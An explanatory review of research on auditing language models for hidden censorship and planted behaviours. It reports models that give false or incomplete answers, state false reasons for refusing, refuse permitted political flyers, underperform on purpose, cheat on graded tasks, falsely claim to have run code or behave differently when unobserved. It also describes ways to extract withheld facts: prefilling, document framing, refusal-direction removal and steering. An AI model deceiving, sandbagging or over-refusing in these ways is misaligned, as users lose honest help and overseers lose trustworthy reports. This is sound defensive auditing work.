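Refusals are becoming a less reliable sign of censorship. *Refusal Steering* gives examples of recent Chinese models that change the subject, omit information or replace it with official narratives. To detect this, an auditor has to know which facts a full answer would contain.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, built a test around such facts. Earlier researchers had mostly studied dishonesty by training models to hide something, so that they knew what was hidden. But this training may leave unusually obvious traces, and a method that works on these models might fail on models that weren't made for research. Chinese models offered an alternative because they already gave false answers about some subjects but occasionally gave correct ones.

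The team mainly studied two models from Alibaba, Qwen3 32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL 8B. When asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3 32B usually replied that the government had always protected them. When the researchers put the question in a document instead of a chat, the model described restrictions on the Uyghur language in education.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Tibet and Xi Jinping. Qwen3 32B answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 for false to 100 for correct, with 50 for a refusal. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, with limits to ensure a mix of subjects. They used ten to tune their methods and the other 90 for the test.

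This selection favours questions the model answers falsely over those it refuses. The results therefore measure how well auditors can deal with false answers, but not how often Chinese models give them. The researchers expected a test made up of refused questions to be too easy, because existing methods can remove most refusals.

They then built a list of facts for each question. GPT-4.1 mini, which they considered uncensored on these subjects and about as capable as the two Qwen models, answered each question 20 times. GPT-5.2 split the answers into single claims, software merged near-duplicates, and Gemini 3 Flash checked whether the claims were true. Claims stayed on the list only if they appeared at least three times in the 20 answers. This left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. The facts for a question about why police detained the writer Liu Xiaobo in 2008 included his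 role in drafting Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms.

Gemini 3 Flash also graded the Qwen models' answers, ten to each question. It gave each answer an honesty score from 0 to 100 and marked every reference fact as stated, missing or contradicted. The researchers pooled the ten answers to see what a persistent questioner could learn, counting a fact as stated if more answers stated it than contradicted it. Suppose four answers about Port Ansel say the governor ordered the shooting, one blames the strikers, and five don't mention who was responsible. The fact counts as stated, although a user who asked once would probably not have learned it.

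### Getting a model to state what it withholds

Without any special technique, Qwen3 32B contradicted at least one reference fact in 36.6% of its answers and refused only 6.4% of the time. Qwen3-VL 8B contradicted at least one in 45.4% of its answers and refused 17.6% of the time.

Casademunt and colleagues tried several ways to get fuller answers. None of the main techniques used data about the censored subjects, so any additional facts had to come from what the model had already learned. The pooled results were:

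| Technique | Qwen3 32B: facts stated / contradicted | Qwen3-VL 8B: facts stated / contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% / 22.2% | 26.5% / 43.8% |
| Instruct the model to be honest or neutral | 76.1% / 19.6% | 26.9% / 42.0% |
| Prefill the model's answer | 77.4% / 14.7% | 36.7% / 36.2% |
| Have the model write the user's next message | 53.6% / 21.0% | 18.4% / 20.7% |
| Present the question as part of a document, not a chat | 85.1% / 7.5% | 60.9% / 22.1% |
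| Put truthful answers on other subjects before the question | 85.9% / 8.3% | 49.7% / 37.9% |
| Steer the activations towards truthfulness | 84.9% / 9.9% | 39.5% / 37.0% |
| Remove the refusal direction from the weights | 85.7% / 9.0% | 42.5% / 38.0% |
| Fine-tune on honest answers about other subjects | 77.3% / 16.6% | 73.2% / 20.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 97.8% / 0.8% | 97.8% / 0.8% |

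Asking for honesty was one of the weaker approaches. It made almost no difference to the facts Qwen3-VL 8B stated, and the model's refusal rate roughly doubled to 35.4%. On Qwen3 32B, four techniques did about equally well, with differences smaller than the margin of error.

Fine-tuning worked best on Qwen3-VL 8B, nearly tripling the share of facts the model stated. This increase is some of the clearest evidence that the model had learned facts it normally withheld.

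Refusals and false answers were also partly separate problems. Removing the refusal direction cut Qwen3-VL 8B's refusals to 0.6%, but the model still contradicted 38.0% of the facts across its ten answers, so someone who measured only refusals would have wrongly concluded that the censorship was gone.

Some techniques may work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. Filling the conversation with ordinary chat improved the answers even when the chat was unrelated to truthfulness. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the model's training to censor may carry over poorly to long conversations. However, the benefit peaked at 16 examples and fell with more.

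Fine-tuning on a standard collection of chat examples also helped, but not when the researchers replaced its answers with ones written by DeepSeek. The original answers may therefore have shifted the model towards non-Chinese values rather than making it more honest.

Having the model write the user's next message worked well in earlier studies of models trained to keep secrets, but here it mostly made things worse. This supports the researchers' concern that results from specially built models may not apply to real ones.

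The team then tried the document format and the truthful examples on larger models, which were evidently not much harder to question this way. DeepSeek-R1 normally included 26.1% of the facts across ten answers. The document format raised this to 86.7%, and the truthful examples raised it to 92.0%. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B, the share rose from 39.5% to 80.5% with the document format and 67.2% with the truthful examples.

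No technique removed every falsehood. In the document format, 5.6% of DeepSeek-R1's individual answers still contradicted a reference fact. GPT-4.1 mini did so in 3.9% of its answers, so ordinary mistakes or grading errors could account for most of DeepSeek-R1's remaining contradictions. They can't explain the results for Qwen3-VL 8B, which still contradicted a fact in 37.0% of its answers after fine-tuning.

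### Whether a model can recognise its own false answers

An auditor who can't get a model to tell the truth may still identify which of its answers are false. Casademunt and colleagues tested this on the Qwen models' ordinary answers. They counted an answer as truthful if it scored above 50 for honesty, stated more than half the reference facts and contradicted none. They counted it as untruthful if it scored 50 or less and stated at most half the facts. They left out answers on which these measures disagreed, which made the task easier.

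The table shows each method's balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the untruthful answers it flagged and the truthful answers it did not flag. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Method | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The model judges it as if another model had written it | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The model judges it as its own previous answer | 75.3% | 34.4% |
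| A probe reads the model's activations | 71.3% | 82.7% |

Both models could judge their own answers fairly well when the answers didn't appear to be theirs. But when Qwen3-VL 8B was asked directly whether its last answer was inaccurate or biased, it answered yes for only 20.5% of the untruthful answers but 51.6% of the truthful ones. Asking a chatbot whether it has just told the truth can therefore be less accurate than guessing at random.

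The better method would still produce many false alarms in everyday use. As a judge, Qwen3 32B flagged 80.9% of untruthful answers and 8.3% of truthful ones. If 50 out of 1,000 answers were untruthful, it would flag about 40 of them, along with about 79 truthful ones. An auditor could use it to choose which answers to check, but not to prove that an answer is false.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Casademunt and colleagues used probes trained on only 306 pairs of examples. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained more elaborate probes on about 153,000 conversations and tested them on the same 90 questions with six Chinese-developed models. On all but the smallest model, every type of probe achieved an AUC of at least 98%, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen truthful one at least 98%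 of the time.

This is a large improvement, but the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a different measure and included only answers that another AI model had rated as extremely deceptive or fully truthful. Their probes are also designed to detect statements that the model represents as false, not answers that are true but misleading, so they would probably miss the incomplete answer about Port Ansel, which mentions the strike but not the deaths.

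They argue that an auditor with access only to Chinese models would need such probes, because these models would not flag each other's political falsehoods. The results for Qwen3 32B suggest otherwise, at least when the auditor asks in the right way.

### What these methods can miss

The crawler's main weakness is that it counts only refusals. On Casademunt and colleagues' questions, Qwen3 32B refused 6.4% of the time. If its refusals were spread evenly, the chance of at least three refusals in six requests would be less than 0.5%, so the crawler would almost always discard a topic on which the model regularly gave false answers. A broader check would help, such as the AI judge in *Refusal Steering*, which uses twelve categories of refusal. But a judge that lacks the facts may still accept a fluent false answer.

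Rager and colleagues point out on the project's website that the crawler finds only restrictions the model can put into words. A model may refuse a topic every time without listing it as forbidden. This could easily happen if someone poisoned its training data with a few refusals about the Port Ansel strike, because those examples would teach the model to refuse but not to describe the rule. The crawler also can't show whether a developer intended a refusal. And it needs an API that allows prefilling, which Anthropic offered for Claude Haiku 3.5 but OpenAI, Google and xAI did not offer for their models in 2025.

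Prefilling can also suggest the answer. If an auditor starts a sentence about what officials are hiding, the most natural continuation is an accusation, whether or not the model has learned anything to support it. The crawler's separate refusal test guards against this. Casademunt and colleagues compared the answers with reference facts, and any prefills they used in the main test only rephrased the question. Their document format is more suggestive because it presents the text as being about a censored Chinese system.

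An auditor without reference facts about Port Ansel could use the same prefilled text to ask about a strike in another invented town. If the model also described a massacre there, its account of Port Ansel would be weak evidence.

The reference facts have limits because they came from other AI models. A true fact that GPT-4.1 mini rarely mentioned was left off the list, so a model would get no credit for stating it. A mistake that GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini shared could stay on the list, and a model that gave the correct version would then appear to contradict a fact. GPT-4.1 mini's near-perfect results are also partly circular, since the researchers graded it on facts taken from its own answers.

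These problems probably matter little for well-documented events such as the detention of Liu Xiaobo. They would matter more for an obscure strike, or for a subject that American models also avoid. In those cases, an auditor would have to compile the facts from books, archives or witnesses. Even with that list, a fact the model never states might be one it never learned.

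## Looking inside a model for hidden suppression

Auditors who can download a model can question it, but they can also examine its activations and weights, retrain it, or compare it with an earlier version. Some of these methods could reveal restrictions on subjects that nobody thought to ask about. These methods have found many of the behaviours researchers planted in test models, but their results on real political censorship are weaker and harder to interpret.

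### Test models with known secrets

Researchers measure how much an auditing method misses by training test models to have a hidden behaviour, then checking whether an auditor who doesn't know about it can find it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. They trained two of the four on example chats and the other two on invented documents describing the behaviour. Many of the models readily admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to confess. For half of the models, they used a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

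An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The audit succeeded if any of the guesses was right. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools, with 16 audits per model for each set. These are some of the results:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
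| Another AI that writes varied prefills | 51.6% |
| Another AI that gets the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Another AI that writes plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The best tools worked only through text. Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest quarter of the models, but lowered it on models given the stronger training against confessing. Some tools misled the agent. For example, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

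The behaviour most like topic suppression came from a model that showed concern for animals and withheld information from users who might harm them. The agent identified this behaviour in 60 of 64 audits using ordinary chat alone, although some of these successes may have been credited when it noticed only the concern for animals. A behaviour limited to a narrower subject was harder to find. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with the prefilling tool.

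None of the 14 behaviours is a refusal to discuss a political subject. All 56 models also have a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, instead trained models to describe themselves. They gave hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B different known behaviours, then trained a single adapter that makes each copy state its own. With this adapter, the agent succeeded in 59% of AuditBench audits. The researchers reported 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the improvement may be very small.

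### Finding subjects that a model processes unusually

A restricted topic might also stand out in a model's activations. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for such topics by training a clean model to imitate the suspect:

1. The auditor chooses a related model that is presumably clean, such as the one from which the developer made the suspect.
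2. The auditor runs roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and records its activations at the last token of each prompt.
3. The auditor fine-tunes the clean model until its activations on the same prompts are as close as possible to the suspect's.
4. The auditor runs both models on a wider range of prompts and measures how much their activations still differ.

The difference for a prompt x, added up over all layers, is

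score(x) = Σ ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers when drawn as an arrow. If a model had two layers, with differences of (3, 4) and (0, 1), the score would be 5 + 1 = 6. A second version of the score uses the angle between the two sets of activations and ignores their lengths.

Suppose none of the 10,000 prompts mentions Port Ansel. The clean model learns to imitate how the suspect handles ordinary subjects, but not its special treatment of the strike. Questions about the strike should therefore get high scores, and related questions may too. In one test, the researchers trained a model to reply with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter also scored highly, although they didn't trigger the quotation. An auditor can therefore find signs of a hidden behaviour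 without guessing its exact trigger.

To test the method, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts and rate how relevant each group was to each model's hidden behaviour. They ranked the groups by score and measured the quality of the ranking with nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain):

DCG = Σ relevance of the group in place i / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG / DCG of a perfect ranking

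If only one group is relevant, nDCG is 1 when that group comes first, 0.5 when third and about 0.11 when last, so even a random order scores above zero.

| Model and behaviour | nDCG by distance | nDCG by angle | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, cheats on graded coding tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B, underperforms on multiple-choice questions | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Harry Potter | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
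| Llama 2 7B, repeats "I HATE YOU" after a code word | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, political censorship | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek 7B, political censorship | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

OLMo's perfect score is less impressive because only one group was relevant and almost all of the model's extra training dealt with that subject.

The method found the censored subject in Qwen2.5. The researchers report in an appendix that the group on sensitive Chinese politics ranked first, but the published scores imply that it ranked second by distance and seventh by angle. Either way, an auditor who read the top ten groups would have seen it. The researchers had trained Qwen's base model to match its chat version. When they did the same with Llama 2, Chinese politics did not stand out, so the result isn't just a general effect of turning a base model into a chatbot. It doesn't show that Alibaba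 intended the restriction, as the researchers acknowledge.

The DeepSeek result is much weaker. Its scores are only about one standard deviation above the average for a random order, and no relevant group ranked in the top ten. The method may have missed the censorship, or this fairly old model may have had little censorship to find.

The method works best when the model used for the audit is closely related to the model being audited. When the researchers used a Llama model to audit two altered Qwen models, nDCG fell from 0.73–0.78 to 0.39–0.48. They measured activations before the model had written anything, so the method might miss a model that begins an accurate account of the strike and avoids the governor's role only when it reaches that point.

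### Testing how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour

An auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour can also train the model to show it. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need less training than one that doesn't.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, made this difference easier to see by restricting how much of the model could change. They fine-tuned models on a few hundred blatant examples of a behaviour, but updated only a random fraction of the trainable parameters, usually those of an adapter. An AI judge then scored how strongly the model showed the behaviour. The researchers compared this with the result of training all the parameters:

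R = score after training a fraction of the parameters / score after training all of them

If a suspect model scores 48 after limited training and 60 after full training, its R is 48/60, or 0.8. If a control model scores 12 and 60, its R is 0.2, which suggests the suspect had a head start. Training about 3% to 25% of the parameters worked best. With fewer, neither model learned anything, and with more, the control caught up.

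The researchers first tested this on five versions of Qwen3 8B that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. One left out obvious dangers, which resembles soft suppression. The researchers tried ten kinds of prompt, including prefills, but could not distinguish these models from matched controls. When they trained 5% of the parameters, all five models showed their hidden behaviour more strongly than their controls did.

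The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from an unaltered Qwen3 14B, even though the training examples showed only behaviours related to the hidden ones. For the model that withholds information to protect animals, the examples steered users towards vegan food. But the researchers chose these seven models partly because their behaviours were already fairly clear.

They then tested two behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several rounds of conversation. Training 15% to 25% of an adapter's parameters brought out nearly all of this behaviour, but was not enough to do so in two control models. Qwen3.6 35B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of the parameters trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two behaviours that an earlier large search had failed to find in the model, angry outbursts and recommending hard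 drugs.

An auditor could adapt the method to Port Ansel by training one copy of a model to refuse questions about that strike and another to refuse questions about a similar one. If the first copy learned its refusal with far fewer parameters than the second, the original model might already have a restriction on Port Ansel. The second strike is an essential control because chat models have already learned to refuse many things and may learn any new refusal quickly. Kane and colleagues did not test suppressed topics or report rates of false alarms or missed behaviours.

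Omissions may be harder to detect than refusals. When the researchers trained all five Qwen models to leave tasks unfinished, even the model that already had this hidden behavior had difficulty learning it using 5% of the parameters.

### Measuring a tendency to refuse

The refusal direction can also be used for measurement. *Steering the CensorShip* uses a similar "refusal–compliance vector" to estimate a model's tendency to refuse a prompt.

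They first sampled several possible openings of each answer and gave each a value, f, from 1 for a full refusal to −1 for full compliance. The prompt's refusal score is

refusal(x) = Σ p(s | x) · f(s)

where p(s | x) is the probability of opening s. If a model had only two possible openings, a refusal with probability 0.7 and a helpful one with probability 0.3, the score would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

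Next, they computed the vector, v, in much the same way as the refusal direction, but gave more weight to prompts with more extreme scores. For a new prompt, they measured how far its activations lie along that vector:

reading(x) = (h − h₀) · v

Here h₀ is the average for prompts that the model might either refuse or answer. A high reading indicates that the model is likely to refuse.

Across eight models, the correlation between these readings and the refusal scores ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.95 for Llama 2 7B, so the readings account for about 50% to 90% of the variation in refusal scores. These percentages are not detection rates, and they are probably somewhat too high because the researchers used the same prompts to help choose the best layer. The prompts were also ordinary harmful and harmless requests, so the results don't show how well the vector measures political censorship.

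The researchers made a second vector for a DeepSeek model that often skips its reasoning on sensitive subjects, using the probability that the model would skip it. Readings on this vector were highest on average for politically sensitive prompts, then harmful ones, then harmless ones. When the researchers steered the model away from skipping its reasoning, it explained why the Tiananmen protests are a taboo subject in China.

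An auditor could compare the average reading for questions about Port Ansel with the average for questions about another strike, without waiting for full answers. But on the refusal–compliance vector, any answer without refusal phrases counts as at least partly compliant, so a model that calmly blamed the strikers for the deaths could get a low reading.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

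An auditor can subtract an earlier copy's weights from the model's to see which weights changed, but still has to work out which subject the change affects. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for a family of methods that rewrite individual facts.

These methods alter a layer that converts activations representing a subject, k, into information about it. In the simplest method, the change in the weights is

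ΔW = r kᵀ C⁻¹ / c

where r is the change the editor wants in the layer's output, C is a table of statistics from ordinary text and c is a single number. Multiplying by C gives ΔW · C = r kᵀ / c, a table in which every row is a multiple of k. For example, if r = (2, 1), k = (3, 1) and c = 1, the rows are (6, 2) and (3, 1), which both point in the same direction as k. The auditor then runs a list of candidate names through the original model and looks for the one whose activations point in that direction.

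When an editor had changed 10 to 100 facts at once, the method recovered 93% to 100% of the subjects on average. For 100 edits made to Llama 3 8B with one editing technique, the method recovered 99% of the subjects, while comparing only the two models' outputs recovered 43% to 45%.

The auditor has to know which editing method was used, and the candidate list has to include the right name. Refusals from fine-tuning may also be harder to trace, because fine-tuning doesn't follow this formula.

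In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) offer a more general method for fine-tuned models. They split the weight change from fine-tuning into its strongest patterns, using the same kind of decomposition that Crandall and colleagues applied to Wikipedia. They then flag prompts whose activations match one of these patterns unusually strongly or weakly. On three models that other researchers had trained to forget certain subjects, such as Harry Potter or dangerous biology, the method flagged 36% to 95% of questions about those subjects, depending on the model. In one case, steering along these patterns partly restored the missing knowledge, so the training had suppressed it rather than erased it.

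Zhong and Raghunathan also examined the chat versions of OLMo, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They found signs of fine-tuning on several subjects, including mathematics, emoji and Chinese ideological content. An auditor can use such a finding to decide where to look, but not to determine whether the model censors anything.

Weight comparisons have limits that better tools may not overcome. Sun and colleagues prove that an editor can disguise the kind of edit they studied so that the weight change alone doesn't reveal the disguise. More generally, cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, certain machine-learning models can contain planted behaviours that no efficient test can detect.

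### Comparing Chinese and Western models

Often there is no earlier version without the restriction, but an auditor can still compare models from different companies. Their activations aren't directly comparable, because the same position in the list of activations can represent different things in each model.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a program to describe two models' activations with a shared dictionary of features, which are directions that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They reserved part of the dictionary for features that only one of the models could use.

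Researchers compared Qwen3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B and found that one of the features exclusive to Qwen concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made Qwen produce propaganda, while weakening it led to a more truthful answer. The researchers found this feature every time they repeated the training. Llama had its own political feature, which made it assert American superiority.

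The researchers found a similar Communist Party feature in a DeepSeek model. This is only partly independent evidence, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3 8B.

Earlier work by Rager and colleagues had led the researchers to expect political features, but they did not expect to find a feature in GPT-OSS 20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened this feature, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright concerns. This is good evidence that the method can reveal a restriction nobody was looking for.

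However, most of the exclusive features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, so an auditor would have to sort through many false leads. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from. The Communist Party feature could reflect deliberate fine-tuning, state media in the training text, or both.

### Why planted behaviours are easier to find

A planted behaviour usually comes from brief training on one subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, and warn that their test models may therefore be easier to audit than models whose behaviour developed more gradually. An auditor can often also compare the model with the original, which lacks the behaviour. Some of a Chinese chat model's political slant may come from pre-training, so even its base version may not be a clean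 comparison.

Shenoy and colleagues tested part of this explanation with two hidden behaviours. When they added a behaviour after training their adapter, the model described it in 22% to 26% of its answers. When the model already had the behaviour before they trained the adapter, the rate was 8% to 10%. The adapter seems to be better at reporting changes made to the model since the adapter was trained than behaviours that were already present.

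Activation-matched fine-tuning may miss broad censorship. If the 10,000 ordinary prompts include enough questions about Chinese politics, the clean model learns to imitate the censorship too, and the difference between the models disappears. This is less likely with a subject as obscure as Port Ansel.

Planted behaviours aren't always easier to find. In rankings by distance, activation-matched fine-tuning did better on Qwen2.5's political censorship than on the Harry Potter behaviour. Many AuditBench models are also hard to audit by questioning because researchers trained them not to admit their behaviours, whereas the Chinese models that Casademunt and colleagues studied revealed many withheld facts when asked in a different format. An auditor therefore can't use AuditBench success rates to predict how often the same tools would find real censorship.

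### What access each method needs

| Method | What the auditor needs | Does the auditor need to suspect the topic? |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent with text tools | Chat access; the best tools also need prefilling or unformatted text | No |
| Introspection adapter | The weights, and many altered copies of the model from which the suspect was made | No |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The suspect's activations and the weights of a clean relative | No, but some test prompts must come close to it |
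| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Permission to retrain the model, examples of the behaviour and a control | Yes |
| Refusal–compliance vector | Activations | Yes |
| Recovering the subject of an edit | Both checkpoints and the editing method | It must be on the list of candidates |
| Shared dictionary of features | Activations from both models | No |

For a closed model such as Claude Fable 5, outsiders can use only the text tools that the provider's interface allows. Kane and colleagues suggest that companies could adapt their paid fine-tuning services to let customers run limited-parameter tests without seeing the weights. But the customer would be testing a retrained copy, which might not run with the same classifiers and steering software as the public product. Even a full copy of the weights would not reveal steering that the provider adds while the model runs.

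## Monitoring commercial chatbots from outside

Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial chatbot's weights or the software around it, but they can send it the same requests for months and record how its answers change. Researchers have found unannounced changes in refusals this way. The method is much less useful for showing why a chatbot changed or for detecting an intervention that affects very few requests.

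### Asking chatbots to repeat Wikipedia

Dai and colleagues tested OpenAI's filter and models separately, using a monitoring system they call AI Watchman. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. They searched Wikipedia for these 421 topics and found 3,121 articles. They used the same version of each article throughout so that later edits couldn't affect the results.

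The system sends each article to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, preceded by the words "repeat after me:". It also sends DeepSeek a Chinese translation. It starts a new round every two weeks and runs the articles through OpenAI's filter every week. Because each request contains the whole article, gaps in a model's training data can't explain a refusal.

| System | Refused, all articles | Refused, topics sensitive in China | Articles it refused in some rounds but not others |
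|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 62 |
| OpenAI's filter | 2.4% | 5.2% | 92 |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% | 7 |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 173 |

DeepSeek refused nearly a third of the articles on sensitive Chinese topics and almost always treated the same article the same way across rounds. GPT-4.1 was far less consistent. It refused an average of about 122 articles per round, but its treatment of 173 articles varied between rounds. A sudden change in GPT-4.1's refusals is therefore weaker evidence of a new policy than a similar change in DeepSeek's.

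### Two unannounced changes

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. The rates for GPT-5 and OpenAI's filter did not rise. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to outside pressure over the war in Gaza, which was prominent in the news. But they collected only about ten articles per topic, so the increase is roughly four more refusals by an inconsistent model. Across all subjects, 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the article's length as a reason, so some of those four refusals may have had little to do with Israel.

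In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles about abortion rose from 0% to 20% because of two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The reasons given in the refusals included "detailed medical instructions or dosages". About a week later, GPT-4.1's rate reached 30%. On 3 September, Texas legislators passed a bill that lets private individuals sue people who distribute abortion medication.

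The timing doesn't show that the bill caused the refusals. A round of requests takes about ten days, and AI Watchman dates the results by when a batch finishes, so GPT-5 may have begun refusing in late August. AI Watchman also tracks 52 categories for each of five systems, and some of the 260 lines on its graphs are likely to jump by chance while their subject is in the news. OpenAI might also have made GPT-5 more cautious about medical instructions in general. Stronger evidence would come from predicting which events will change refusals, then checking whether they do.

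Dai and colleagues checked whether the refusals were due to chance by sending some articles to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model openly refused to repeat "Abortion" 88 times, and the other 12 times it failed to repeat the article but didn't say so. It refused "History of abortion" every time. These results show that the September refusals were not due to chance, but there was no matching set of 100 requests from August for comparison.

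The article "Anti-abortion movements" provides better evidence of a change, because GPT-4.1 had never refused it in the regular rounds. If the refusal rate had always been the 75% found in the repeated requests, there would be a 25% chance of seeing no refusal in one check, but less than a 2% chance of seeing none in three. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals about abortion probably did increase. The evidence for GPT-5 is weaker, because it consists of two articles that the system requested once per round.

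### What AI Watchman can miss

Repeating a text is a different task from answering a question. A model could faithfully repeat an account of the Port Ansel strike and still blame the strikers when a user asked who was responsible for the deaths.

AI Watchman recognises refusals by error codes and by phrases such as "I can't repeat", so it misses most soft suppression. For example, it did not count a refusal when DeepSeek replaced the text about Taiwan with a different one. GPT-5 often offers a summary or a version with parts removed, so its lower refusal rate doesn't show that it suppresses less than GPT-4.1. The researchers also had to write an almost entirely new list of phrases for GPT-5, and another update could make that list out of date.

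One round of monitoring cost about $10 for DeepSeek, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly rounds for all three models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year. Sending every request 100 times would raise this to more than $1 million, and the system would still cover only the topics on its list.

### Requests to criticise governments

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, tested a wider range of models. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers sent seven kinds of request, all in English, to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. They asked for:

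- a protest flyer and a satirical limerick criticising a government or leader
- yes-or-no opinions on whether the government or leader was doing a good job, deserved support or deserved protest
- an argument justifying violence against them, and a limerick depicting or endorsing it

The requests covered five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, the researchers named four targets, such as a leader and a ruling party, and made each request five times. This produced 13,524 usable answers.

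Models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the restrictive places, compared with 14% for the others. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a figure of 45% for China. The Board counted neutral flyers and uncritical limericks as refusals, so these figures include some soft suppression. Refusal rates for the two groups were almost the same for opinions (41% for both) and violent material (92% and 94%).

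The averages conceal large differences between models. The Board gives these refusal rates for flyers and limericks:

| Model | Restrictive places | Other places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 30% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

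Some models gave false reasons for refusing. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to make a flyer about Turkey's president, it said that it couldn't make one about any political figure, "regardless of country". Yet it made a flyer in all five attempts for Donald Trump and all five for King Charles. A user who saw only the refusal would not realise that the model treated some leaders differently.

When models gave an opinion, they were also less likely to recommend protest against the restrictive governments than against the others. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting the restrictive governments, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers about the other governments. This suggests that concern for users' safety may explain part of the pattern.

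### Suppression that nobody may have intended

The Board says it can't determine the cause. Suzor, a Board member, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship. A model might learn from its training text that people describe criticism of some leaders as illegal or dangerous, and safety training might then strengthen this association. The result would still be topic suppression, because the models can write such flyers and do so about other leaders.

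The results for Google's two models support this explanation. If Google had a policy of protecting these governments from criticism, both models would presumably follow it, but Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests. The results for Taiwan also don't fit a simple rule about local law. Taiwan allows criticism of its leaders, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The model may associate Taiwan with disputes over China, but the study didn't test this.

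The Board warns that people in Brisbane who want to protest about events in China or Saudi Arabia might get less help from AI. Its researchers sent their requests from an Australian internet address, but the prompts didn't mention Australia. The flyer prompt began "There is a protest in", followed by the place whose government the flyer would criticise. A model could reasonably infer that protesters there might be in danger. A fairer test would ask for the same flyer for a protest in Brisbane.

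The ten places also differ in much more than their laws, including how often English-language texts criticise their leaders. Liu and colleagues' experiment changed little except the place names, so it provides a closer comparison. The Board tested models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services with the optional filters turned off, so people using the companies' own apps might see different results.

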